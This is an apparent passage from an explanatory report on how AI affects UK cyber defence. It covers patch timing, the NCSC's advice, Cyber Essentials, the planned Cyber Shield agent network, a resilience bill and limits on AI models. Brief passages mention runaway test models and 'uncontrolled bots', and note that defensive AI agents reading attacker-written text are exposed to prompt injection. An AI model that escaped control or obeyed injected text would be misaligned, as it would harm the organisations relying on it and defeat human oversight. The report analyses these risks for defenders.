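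According to Martin, the argument then depends on how each side knows whether it has succeeded. An attacker can usually tell at once, because an exploit either works or fails, and malware either contacts the attacker's server ("calls home") or doesn't. Automated tools do well with such clear signals because they can try something, check the result and try again. Defenders rarely get a clear signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder has escaped notice.

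Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker's mistake may only mean that the attack fails, but defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A patch can take down the VPN, the secure connection that staff use to work from home, and a new firewall rule can block a business function. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He adds that some directors would see little difference between an attack that stops the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

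Such an accident happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, with no attacker involved. Imperial College London's *The UK Cyber Growth Action Plan* warns that one such mistake can have global consequences, and treats accountability for autonomous defence as an open question.

Attackers and defenders do not always differ so sharply. Chismon's description fits criminals who attack thousands of companies much better than it fits an intelligence service, for which success can be hard to recognise and a clumsy attempt can have serious consequences. Some defensive work also produces a clear result. Someone who suspects a flaw in a program can try to exploit it on a test copy, where nothing important will break.

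Waiting for approval is risky too, and the risk grows as attackers get faster. Suppose that installing a patch immediately carries a 2% chance of an outage that would cost £100,000, an expected loss of £2,000. A week of testing would prevent the outage but leave the flaw open for that week. If the chance of a break-in during the week is 0.1% and a break-in would cost £1 million, the expected loss from waiting is £1,000, so the company should test first. If AI raises the chance of a break-in to 1% and the outage risk stays the same, the expected loss from waiting rises to £10,000, so the company should install the patch immediately.

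### Five tests for acting without approval

Chismon's post includes five tests for judging how risky it is to automate a defensive action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The questions in the table are based on the ordinary meanings of those words, and the two examples are invented.

| Test | Question | Disconnecting one office laptop | Updating every controller at a water treatment works |
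|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many systems does the action affect? | One | The whole plant |
| Impact | What happens if it is a mistake? | One person loses a morning's work | The town may lose its water supply |
| Criticality | How important are the systems? | Usually not very | Extremely |
| Predictability | Will the action do what is expected? | Almost always | Uncertain with old equipment |
| Reversibility | Can staff undo it quickly? | Within minutes | Perhaps only by visiting each machine |

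Most actions fall between these extremes, and an action can do well on four tests but still be dangerous because of the fifth. For example, deleting a single file affects very little, but nobody can undo it without a backup.

Chismon advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts. *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, joint guidance from New Zealand's NCSC (August 2026), likewise recommends AI for analysis, setting priorities and supporting decisions. These uses are safe mainly because they change nothing on the network, which also means they cannot stop an intruder unless someone is available to act on the analysis. The actions that would do most to match the speed of an AI agent, such as cutting off machines or installing patches automatically, need the most care.

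Chismon acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on, and promised a research agenda on the subject. The NCSC (2026) has since added a chapter on AI to its research problem book.

### Whether the two statements conflict

Some of the conflict arises because the statements concern different times. Chismon described what defenders can do now, and expected agentic defence to take time, effort and research. The Annual Review's claim is about the future, and the agency cautioned that the advantage is "not a given" and depends on clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, has looked further ahead to AI agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention, according to Computer Weekly. The three officials' statements could describe successive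 stages, with people approving actions now and agents acting alone later.

But the word "remain" implies that defenders already have the advantage, while Chismon thinks attackers can currently use AI more freely. Both claims can be true because the review's is about who controls the systems, and Chismon's is about how freely each side can use AI. A defender could start the year well ahead of an intruder, gain less from AI, and still end the year ahead by a smaller margin.

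The NCSC counts the ability to change systems as an advantage for defenders, while Chismon's main worry is that changes can go wrong. Both points are right, because owners control their systems but also lose money when those systems stop. How much an organisation benefits from this control depends on how often it can make changes safely. A company with a test copy of its ordering system and a quick way to undo an update can make many changes a month. A company with neither may reasonably be afraid to change anything, and so benefits little from its control.

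It is hard to say what would prove the structural advantage claim wrong. No report gives it a date or a term from the probability yardstick, such as "likely", and if attackers did better than expected, the agency could answer that organisations had not invested enough. The evidence is also lopsided, because successful attacks leave records and nobody keeps a comparable record of the break-ins that defences prevented. In February 2026 Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, commented on the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts. He had seen little evidence of AI carrying out attacks by then, but he expected such attacks to appear in incident data as an increase in attackers' speed and competence.

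In one defensive success that became public, Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. But the case also means that attackers had started using AI to develop such exploits. The same article quotes the NCSC's Paul Chichester, who encouraged defenders to use the new models to their advantage and told them that attackers "aren't omnipotent".

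### The balance before AI

Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, argued in a 2025 paper for the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford that three principles had long kept attackers and defenders in rough balance, and that AI might be disturbing that balance, Computer Weekly reported. The first is that computer systems on which people's safety depends, such as those in air traffic control, tend to have fail-safes. The second is that the most dangerous capabilities stay with the most capable actors, who tend to be fairly rational and aware of the risk of escalation. The third is that people who can use advanced code to do harm can normally also use it to do good, which offsets the harm.

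AI has put the most pressure on the second principle. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models, not just the leading ones. If a hacking capability costs only a few dollars, it will reach people who have never thought about escalation.

Fail-safes have changed less, since a mechanical valve that opens under high pressure works the same way whether or not the attacker used AI. However, an engineer who designed a fail-safe against accidents may not have considered that someone might deliberately disable it. GCHQ similarly noted, in an interview for BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, that many industrial control systems in critical infrastructure were not originally designed with security in mind.

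Hopes for defence rest mostly on the third principle, which some good evidence supports. A guest commentary for RUSI cites a Stanford study in which an AI system outperformed most human professionals in certain types of penetration testing on live enterprise networks. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. An intruder could use the same ability, but the network's owner can test first, using passwords and network plans that an outsider lacks, and fix any weaknesses found.

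### What defenders have found

AI has helped defenders most in searching for flaws, which has the clear success signal that Chismon says most defensive work lacks. As evidence, Horne cited hundreds of fixes in single updates and roughly a thousand in one month for the Linux kernel. Since 2024, though, the kernel's developers have given a CVE entry to almost any bug fix that might affect security, so many of the thousand flaws were probably of little use to an attacker.

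Still, a flaw that developers remove is gone for good in every updated copy, so faster discovery could make software steadily safer. In an invented example, a program has 1,000 serious flaws. Each month its developers find and fix 5% of the flaws and accidentally add 50 new ones, so the total never changes. If AI raises the discovery rate to 20%, the total falls until the developers are again removing only 50 a month, which happens at

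50 ÷ 0.20 = 250 flaws

After a year the program would be down to about 300 flaws. The benefit would be smaller if programmers also used AI to write much more code, and so added new flaws faster. Attackers would also have better tools for finding the remaining flaws. But developers have a head start, because they can check new code before anyone outside the company sees it.

The British government has tried this on its own systems in Project DROMOS, but the hundreds of issues it found were only "potential". A model can report flaws that do not exist or that nobody could exploit, so a person has to check its reports. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, reported in June that in another such exercise departments had found more than 400 vulnerabilities by testing the most advanced models, and that the government had patched hundreds. By December, iTnews'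 *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) put the number at over 1,300 across 18 departments, an average of about 72 each. These counts may overlap, so they should not be added together.

The 1,300 flaws in the December figure existed before anyone looked for them, and a department with a low count may only have searched less thoroughly. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) presented the figure as a serious concern about the resilience of government technology. It would be more useful to know how many of the flaws were serious and how long the departments took to fix them.

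### From a fix to a protected system

A fix protects only the people who install it. After the Linux kernel's developers correct a flaw, a company that packages Linux has to adopt the fix. The maker of a router or a medical scanner may then have to build it into its own software, and the owner has to install the update. Each step can take weeks, and owners of unsupported devices never get the fix. AI has greatly sped up correcting the flaw, but the later steps depend on contracts, testing and staff.

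Companies that run software for their customers avoid most of this delay. When a web-based email provider fixes a flaw on its own machines, millions of customers are protected from it the same day without doing anything. Faster discovery therefore helps these companies far more than it helps the distributor with its forgotten remote access server. It may even make that server less safe, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

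The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows both the value of patches and their limits. It spread between computers by itself, using a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had issued a patch about two months earlier. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that it reached between 3 and 16 million computers, but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand because someone activated a "kill switch" in its code. MalwareTech cites this history to argue that attacks at machine speed are old, and that organisations should stop trying to fight AI with AI. Patched computers were safe from the Windows exploit however fast WannaCry spread, and they needed no AI to protect them.

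The comparison is imperfect because WannaCry kept repeating one method, whereas an AI agent that meets a patched system can look for a reused password or a mistake in the settings instead. A single patch therefore achieves less against an agent. Patching is still worthwhile because it removes one of the agent's options, and Chismon similarly tells organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way.

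### Two hundred exposed systems

An invented example shows what happens to organisations that patch at different rates when attackers speed up. Three organisations each have 200 systems that anyone can reach from the internet, all with a flaw that the software's maker has just announced and fixed. The first organisation can patch 100 systems a day, the second 10 and the third two. Each unpatched system adds one system-day of exposure for every day that attackers are exploiting the flaw.

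| Systems patched per day | Days to finish | Unpatched when exploitation begins after ten days | Exposure | Unpatched when exploitation begins after one day | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 | 190 | 1,805 |
| 2 | 100 | 180 | 8,100 | 198 | 9,801 |

If an organisation has *N* systems and patches *r* of them a day at a steady pace, and exploitation begins on day *t* before it has finished, its exposure is

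(*N* − *rt*)² ÷ 2*r*

For the second organisation, this gives 100² ÷ 20 = 500 system-days if attackers need ten days, and 190² ÷ 20 = 1,805 system-days if they need one day.

The earlier start makes the second organisation's exposure 3.6 times as large. The slowest organisation's exposure rises by only 21%, because it was already leaving most of its systems open for months. It has about 16 times the second organisation's exposure in the ten-day case, but only about five times as much in the one-day case. The gap between the second organisation and the fastest grows from 500 system-days to 1,755. Faster attacks therefore push a reasonably diligent organisation towards the group that was already heavily exposed.

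If an intruder needs only one open system, it makes more sense to count the days on which any system is open. The pattern is similar by that count. The fastest organisation goes from 0 such days to 1, the second from 10 to 19, and the slowest from 90 to 99.

More discoveries can also hurt the second organisation. Suppose the maker of another program on the same 200 systems announces a flaw on the same day, and the patch has to be installed separately. The organisation now has 400 installations to do at its usual ten a day. After ten days, 300 remain, and the exposure is

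300² ÷ 20 = 4,500 system-days

which is nine times as much as with one flaw. Software makers can prevent some of this by combining fixes. Hundreds of fixes in a single update need only one installation per system, so Horne's figures do not mean hundreds of times more work. But nobody combines the updates of unrelated companies, and when AI finds flaws in all their products at once, an organisation with a fixed number of staff can become less safe because of discoveries that defenders made.

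### The gap between organisations

In this example the structural advantage helps the fastest organisation a great deal and the slowest only a little, although both own their systems. This gives some support to the NCSC's 2025 judgement that a digital divide would open, but no public data yet measure one. The example also suggests that the divide will separate organisations that finish patching before attackers are ready from those that don't. An organisation that takes nine days will finish in time if attackers need ten, but if attackers need only one, almost everyone who installs patches by hand will be too late.

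Officials have described the digital divide in two ways. Greenberg, in *AI Ushering in A “Digital Divide” in Cybersecurity, NCSC Warns*, reported the 2025 version, a divide between organisations that can keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that cannot. In the BCS interview, GCHQ instead described a divide between organisations that can and cannot adopt AI for defence, and called it the biggest emerging risk.

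None of the organisations in the example uses AI. The fastest might just let its software update automatically, which has been possible for decades. A dental practice whose six computers install updates overnight could keep up with attackers better than a hospital that has a large security team but tests every patch for a month. AI would help the hospital more, for instance by testing patches faster, so the second definition is useful for large organisations with complicated systems. But it could mislead many small organisations into buying an AI product before they turn on automatic updates.

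*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI's introduction to a joint post with the NCSC, predicts that AI will help harden systems and detect threats. This help will reach organisations unevenly. The government could run DROMOS because it had access to advanced models and people who could check the results. A small council may be able to afford the model but have nobody to fix the flaws it finds.

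Organisations on the right side of the divide also have reason to worry about the others. Suppose a well-run hospital depends on 20 suppliers, each with a 2% chance a year of a breach serious enough to disrupt it, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one such breach is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If the suppliers fall behind and the chance for each doubles to 4%, the hospital's risk rises to 56%, however quickly it patches its own systems.

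## What organisations and governments should do

A hospital cannot patch its suppliers' computers, so governments and the companies that make and run software have to do part of the work. How much they need to do depends on the cause of the problem. If Horne is right that the main problem is neglected technology, its owners should look after it better. If attacks have become too fast for people to stop, defenders need software that can act for them. If the problem is weak commercial incentives, as Whitehouse complains, new laws are needed. People who blame the AI models themselves will want to limit who can use them.

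### The NCSC's advice in order

According to O'Sullivan, Horne used his speech on 3 November to ask leaders to fix underinvestment, stop connecting systems to the internet unnecessarily, and treat Cyber Essentials as a starting point. The NCSC's post of 1 December, which followed the Zero Energy results, sets out in more detail what technical teams should do and in what order. This account of the post relies on KBY Technologies.

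The first job is to remove internet access from every system that can do without it. An outsider cannot directly attack a machine that he cannot reach, so this helps even against zero-days. The earlier example of 200 exposed systems shows why it makes sense to do this before speeding up patching. The organisation that patched ten systems a day had 1,805 system-days of exposure when attackers needed only one day. If it patches 20 a day instead, its exposure falls to

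(200 − 20)² ÷ 40 = 810 system-days

but if it keeps its old pace and halves the number of exposed systems, the exposure falls to

(100 − 10)² ÷ 20 = 405 system-days

The main drawback is inconvenience. Shops have to reach the food distributor's ordering website, but its payroll system may be online only because a manager once wanted to check it from home. The NCSC suggests moving many such systems behind a VPN or an identity management system, which checks who users are before letting them through. That gateway then becomes the most urgent machine to patch, because remote access services are one of the four usual ways attackers get into large organisations.

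For systems that must stay online, the NCSC wants organisations to install patches "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor continuously. Fast patching closes known flaws before most attackers can use them, but it doesn't protect against flaws that have no fix. It also risks outages and makes staffing expensive. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four and a half employees working 37.5 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. The NCSC had already warned organisations, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, to get ready for a wave of patches that would address decades of technical debt.

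Few small firms can pay for a night shift, but they can turn on automatic updates or hire a company to run their systems. In December the NCSC launched a badge for managed IT services that meet its standards. KBY Technologies' *Cyber Essentials Compatible Managed Service* points out that the badge covers one named service and does not certify the customer.

The NCSC says owners of old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor should plan to replace or remove them, and until then should assume that someone may already have broken in. Replacing or removing a system is the only lasting answer to flaws that its maker will never fix, but it is often the most expensive step, because the old machine may still do its job. A hospital scanner, for example, can take good pictures with an unsupported computer inside it. Isolating the scanner on its own network costs far less than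 buying a new one, but makes sharing the pictures slower.

Horne wants directors to deal with this expense. Ingham reports his advice to the leader of any large organisation that has no technology renewal programme reporting to the board: "by Monday lunch you should" have one. A programme set up that quickly could be little more than a presentation, and it will help only if the board then funds it.

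The fourth step is stronger sign-in, particularly for administrators and people working remotely. The NCSC prefers passkeys, which replace a password with a secret stored on the user's phone or computer. The device will use a passkey only with the genuine website, so a fake page cannot collect it. Where passkeys are unavailable, the agency recommends a second check such as a code. These measures block most uses of stolen passwords, but they cause some trouble when people lose their phones. They would not have dealt with the forgotten key in the NCSC's November examples, because programs use such keys to sign in to other programs with no person present to approve the sign-in. Organisations therefore also have to find and cancel old keys.

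Finally, organisations should keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack. These measures shorten the disruption whatever method the attacker used, though they don't keep attackers out. A rehearsal takes staff away from their work for about a day, but it can reveal gaps in the plan. The distributor might discover, for example, that its only list of emergency phone numbers is on a server that the gang could lock.

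In its post of 24 November, quoted by Martin, the NCSC wrote that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. That is probably true of each attack in hindsight, but much harder to achieve in advance. Imagine an organisation with 1,000 systems, each with a 99.9% chance of being set up correctly, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are correct is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

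so even this very careful organisation probably has at least one mistake for an AI agent to find. The basics therefore have to include limiting what an intruder can do after getting in.

### What Cyber Essentials achieves

Organisations can be certified for following part of this advice through the Cyber Essentials scheme. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* describes the scheme as the government's recommended minimum for organisations of all sizes. It covers five technical controls against common internet attacks: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access and malware protection. Organisations assess themselves for the basic certificate, while the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, requires an outside audit.

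The most impressive evidence for the scheme is the government's claim that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reports the figure without saying how the government calculated it. A comparison of this kind can mislead, because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate in the first place. Say that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year and careless ones 15%, that only careful firms get certified, and that a fifth of uncertified firms are careful too. The average chance for uncertified firms is then

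0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.2%

and certified firms would be 92% less likely to claim even if the certificate did nothing at all. The controls very likely do help, since they block methods that attackers use constantly, but this figure cannot show how much.

Few organisations have the certificate. Muncaster reports that the scheme awarded a record 61,430 in the year to June 2026, a rise of 20%, but nearly three-quarters were renewals. Britain has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses. Even if every certificate had gone to a different one of these businesses, only about 1.1% would have received one.

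On 3 November the government cut the price of Cyber Essentials certification for these businesses by 75%. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) gives the new price as £80 to £125 plus VAT. The full price is therefore £320 to £500, and the subsidy £240 to £375. The discount applies to a first certification, according to EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* (2026). Chapman's *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification* (2026) puts the fund at £2.4 million. If all of that goes on discounts, it will pay for 6,400 to 10,000 certificates, enough for less than 0.2% of small and medium-sized businesses.

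The fee may not be what holds firms back. DCMS cites an estimate that a significant attack costs an average of £195,000. At £150 including VAT, the certificate would pay for itself if it cut a firm's yearly chance of such a loss by about 0.08 percentage points. If the firm also had to spend £3,000 on new equipment and staff time to pass, the chance would have to fall by about 1.6 percentage points. Small firms usually have less to lose than the average victim, so their chance of an attack would have to fall further.

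Pressure from customers could do more, because a supplier that might lose its biggest contract has a much better reason to apply for a certificate than one offered £375 off. The NCSC tells businesses that a growing number of organisations require certified suppliers. That is hard to reconcile with Muncaster's report that, according to the government, nobody sought a certificate last year because a customer had asked. More than 230 businesses have signed the voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to demanding the certificate throughout their supply chains. They can nominate small suppliers for free certification, funded by a separate grant of up to £7 million.

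The scheme's rules have also become stricter. Kehoe (2026), in *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials' new rules*, describes failings that now mean automatic failure. But the scheme has long allowed 14 days for important updates, while the NCSC now wants exposed systems patched within hours, so a company can pass and still patch too slowly to meet the agency's latest advice.

### National defences run by AI

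The government plans to counter attacks at machine speed with Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents. Its first phase has £60 million, which includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies, according to DCMS. Martin reports that the NCSC will supply the platform and threat information, while security companies and open-source developers build agents that work inside organisations. At first the agents will focus on detecting and blocking attacks.

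A national network could share defences between organisations better than separate products can. If an agent at one council recognises a new attack at 2 a.m., agents at every other council could block it minutes later without waiting for staff. This would work well against noisy attack frameworks such as Artex, which try the same kinds of weakness at one organisation after another.

No public trial has shown that such a network works at national scale, and Chismon doubts that autonomous defence is ready to rely on. False alarms would be a serious problem even for a very accurate system. With agents in 10,000 organisations, each judging 1,000 unusual events a day and wrongly blocking only one harmless event in 100,000, the network would still make

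10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 mistakes a day

Most faults might be trivial, such as a laptop that cannot print, but one might cut off a hospital's link to its laboratory. A bad instruction from the central platform could cause the same fault everywhere at once, much as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024. An attacker who took over the platform would have access to thousands of organisations. The agents would also have to read text that attackers wrote, which would expose them to prompt injection.

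The government can reduce these risks by limiting agents to raising alarms at first, then allowing them to take actions that staff can easily undo. It could also publish the number of wrongful blocks from each trial, which would help other organisations decide whether to trust the system enough to join.

The £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will be part of the NCSC, is meant to find weaknesses before attackers do. DCMS says it will maintain a national picture of vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It will use AI and build on the NCSC's existing projects.

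So far, AI has helped defenders most by finding flaws, and Project DROMOS offers some evidence that this works on government networks. The new centre will have a harder task, because the systems belong to other people. It can see only what is exposed to the internet unless the owners cooperate, and it may be unable to make them act on a warning. The Western Isles council knew about many of its weaknesses for years before the ransomware attack, so another list of them might not have helped. The centre will also have to carefully protect its own list of unfixed flaws across British infrastructure, which would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service.

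Together, the two programmes cost £130 million, about 0.9% of the estimated £14.7 billion that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations each year. They would be worth the money even if they prevented only a small share of those losses. The Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with "uncontrolled bots", a real problem that has already occurred with the runaway test models.

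### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Laws can make organisations pay for security they would otherwise put off. The government's main proposal, the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, began in the Commons, according to the UK Parliament's list of its versions. It went to the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Lords would return to the Bill on 7 December. Both houses must agree on the text before it can become law.

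The existing rules apply to essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers, as a minister explained in a July debate recorded by Westminster Brief. The Bill would add data centres, managed IT providers and critical suppliers. The 2024 attack on the NHS supplier Synnovis shows why including suppliers matters.

Regulated organisations would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would receive both. Data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to tell customers likely to have been harmed. The rules would cover some serious breaches that had not yet disrupted a service, which could include the hidden footholds that worry Horne.

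Reporting an attack can help other organisations defend against similar ones. For example, if three water companies report the same unusual sign-ins on a Monday, the NCSC can warn the others by Tuesday. Compulsory reporting would also produce better data on whether AI-assisted attacks are rising, although the number of known incidents will probably jump when the rules take effect.

The objections are mostly practical. In the first 24 hours the victim often doesn't know what has happened, and the people who must write the report are also trying to remove the intruder. The Bill limits this burden by requiring only basic facts at first. Warnings to customers can also look like phishing, since both may tell people to change a password. Business Quarter cites a survey by Exclaimer in which 46% of British adults said they had doubted whether a message was genuine. Exclaimer sells email products,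 but the problem is plausible.

A bigger weakness is that the Bill leaves out much of the economy. Carmakers such as Jaguar Land Rover would not automatically come under these rules, and neither would most small firms. Customers' contracts and Cyber Essentials would have to cover them instead. Parliament and the government have considered going further. The government floated a ban on buying from risky vendors, according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports a debate on holding executives personally responsible. Personal liability would get directors' attention, but it might also encourage them to hide incidents, which would defeat the purpose of the reporting rules.

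### Making software companies liable

The Budget included plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by insecure products. This is only a consultation, so any law is probably years away.

The case for liability is that the maker can fix a flaw once for everybody, while customers can rarely inspect the software they buy. A security check might cost a software company £1 million and save its 10,000 customers an average of £500 each, or £5 million in total. But if customers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the company may earn nothing extra from the check and be tempted to skip it. Liability would move some of the £5 million loss to the company and give it a reason to pay for the check. AI strengthens this argument because it has made it much cheaper for companies to search their own code for flaws, so a failure to search is harder to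 excuse.

However, all large programs have flaws, and a rule that punished every one would make software more expensive without removing every flaw. Large companies could buy insurance, but small competitors might leave the market. Much of the internet also depends on free code written by volunteers, who could hardly accept responsibility for everyone who uses it. Courts would have trouble dividing the blame when a company sold a flawed product and the customer ignored the patch for six months.

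A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could apply only to companies that sell software and fail to take reasonable precautions, such as checking for well-known types of flaw and providing updates for a stated period. The government already has a voluntary Software Security Code of Practice, which could be the basis for deciding what counts as reasonable, and has recruited 14 more companies to promote it. Liability would still not address customers' own mistakes, including the forgotten keys in the NCSC's autumn cases.

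### Limits on the most capable models

AI companies already restrict some models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra. Governments could make such limits compulsory. Ingham reports that Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, has called for independent tests of AI models before public release. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, resisted making this a legal requirement, saying that Britain could lose access to the best technology if it acted alone.

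The government has nevertheless sought some powers over AI companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment to the Bill of 19 October meant to help officials understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Detailed rules and consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that a new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Officials could use these tests to learn what a model can do, but they could delay its release only if the company agreed or the law allowed them to stop it.

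The usual objection to access limits is that open-weight models trail the leading models by only four to six months, so open-weight models with similar abilities are likely during 2027. Britain could not easily stop a foreign developer from publishing one, and nobody could recall it afterwards. Limits on the leading models would also have made little difference to the autumn attacks, in which criminals mostly ran Artex with cheap Chinese models. Better checks on customers might still have hindered the illegal resellers.

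But a few months can be useful if defenders get the model first. Suppose software makers take 30 days to find a flaw with it and issue a patch. Organisations then take the median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers use, so half of these flaws would still be open after

30 + 87 = 117 days

At the usual pace of patching, organisations would still have nearly half the work to do when the shorter head start of four months ran out, whereas those that patch within days would have finished long before. Restricting models is therefore most useful when defenders are already good at the basics. It would also deny a useful tool to hospitals and small security firms outside the chosen group, as well as to criminals. A short delay with early access for the makers of widely used software seems easier to justify than a permanent ban.

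### Measures that do not depend on who is right

The table compares the measures under the three views of the threat.

| Measure | If AI is transforming attacks | If AI speeds up old methods | If the danger is inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer systems on the internet | Protects even against unknown flaws | Leaves fewer weaknesses to find | Still blocks ordinary attacks |
| Stronger sign-in | Closes one route of several | Closes a common route | Closes a common route |
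| Tested recovery | Vital, because some attacks will succeed | Shortens disruption | Shortens disruption |
| Patching within hours | Helps only once a fix exists | Most useful here | Days may be enough for many firms |
| Incident reporting | Gives early warning | Shows which weaknesses to fix | Would show that the alarm was excessive |
| Cyber Shield | Perhaps necessary | Useful if it makes few mistakes | Poor value |
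| Liability for software makers | Fewer flaws, but probably too late for 2027 | Corrects weak incentives | Corrects weak incentives |
| Limits on models | Buys a few months | Little effect on attackers with cheap tools | Hard to justify |

The first three measures are useful in every column, and an organisation can start on them without waiting for Parliament or for better evidence about AI. The same is true of deleting data it no longer needs, since a gang cannot steal or publish a file that no longer exists. For the government, incident reporting is the safest choice because it is useful under every view and would help show which is right.

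Patching within hours is worth the disruption for systems that face the internet, but a company that patched every factory machine that quickly might cause more outages than it prevented. Cyber Shield is a fairly small gamble. It will take years to build, so if the government waited until the need was certain, the network would arrive too late to help. Hospitals, however, should not let AI agents disconnect their equipment until trials have shown how often the agents are wrong.
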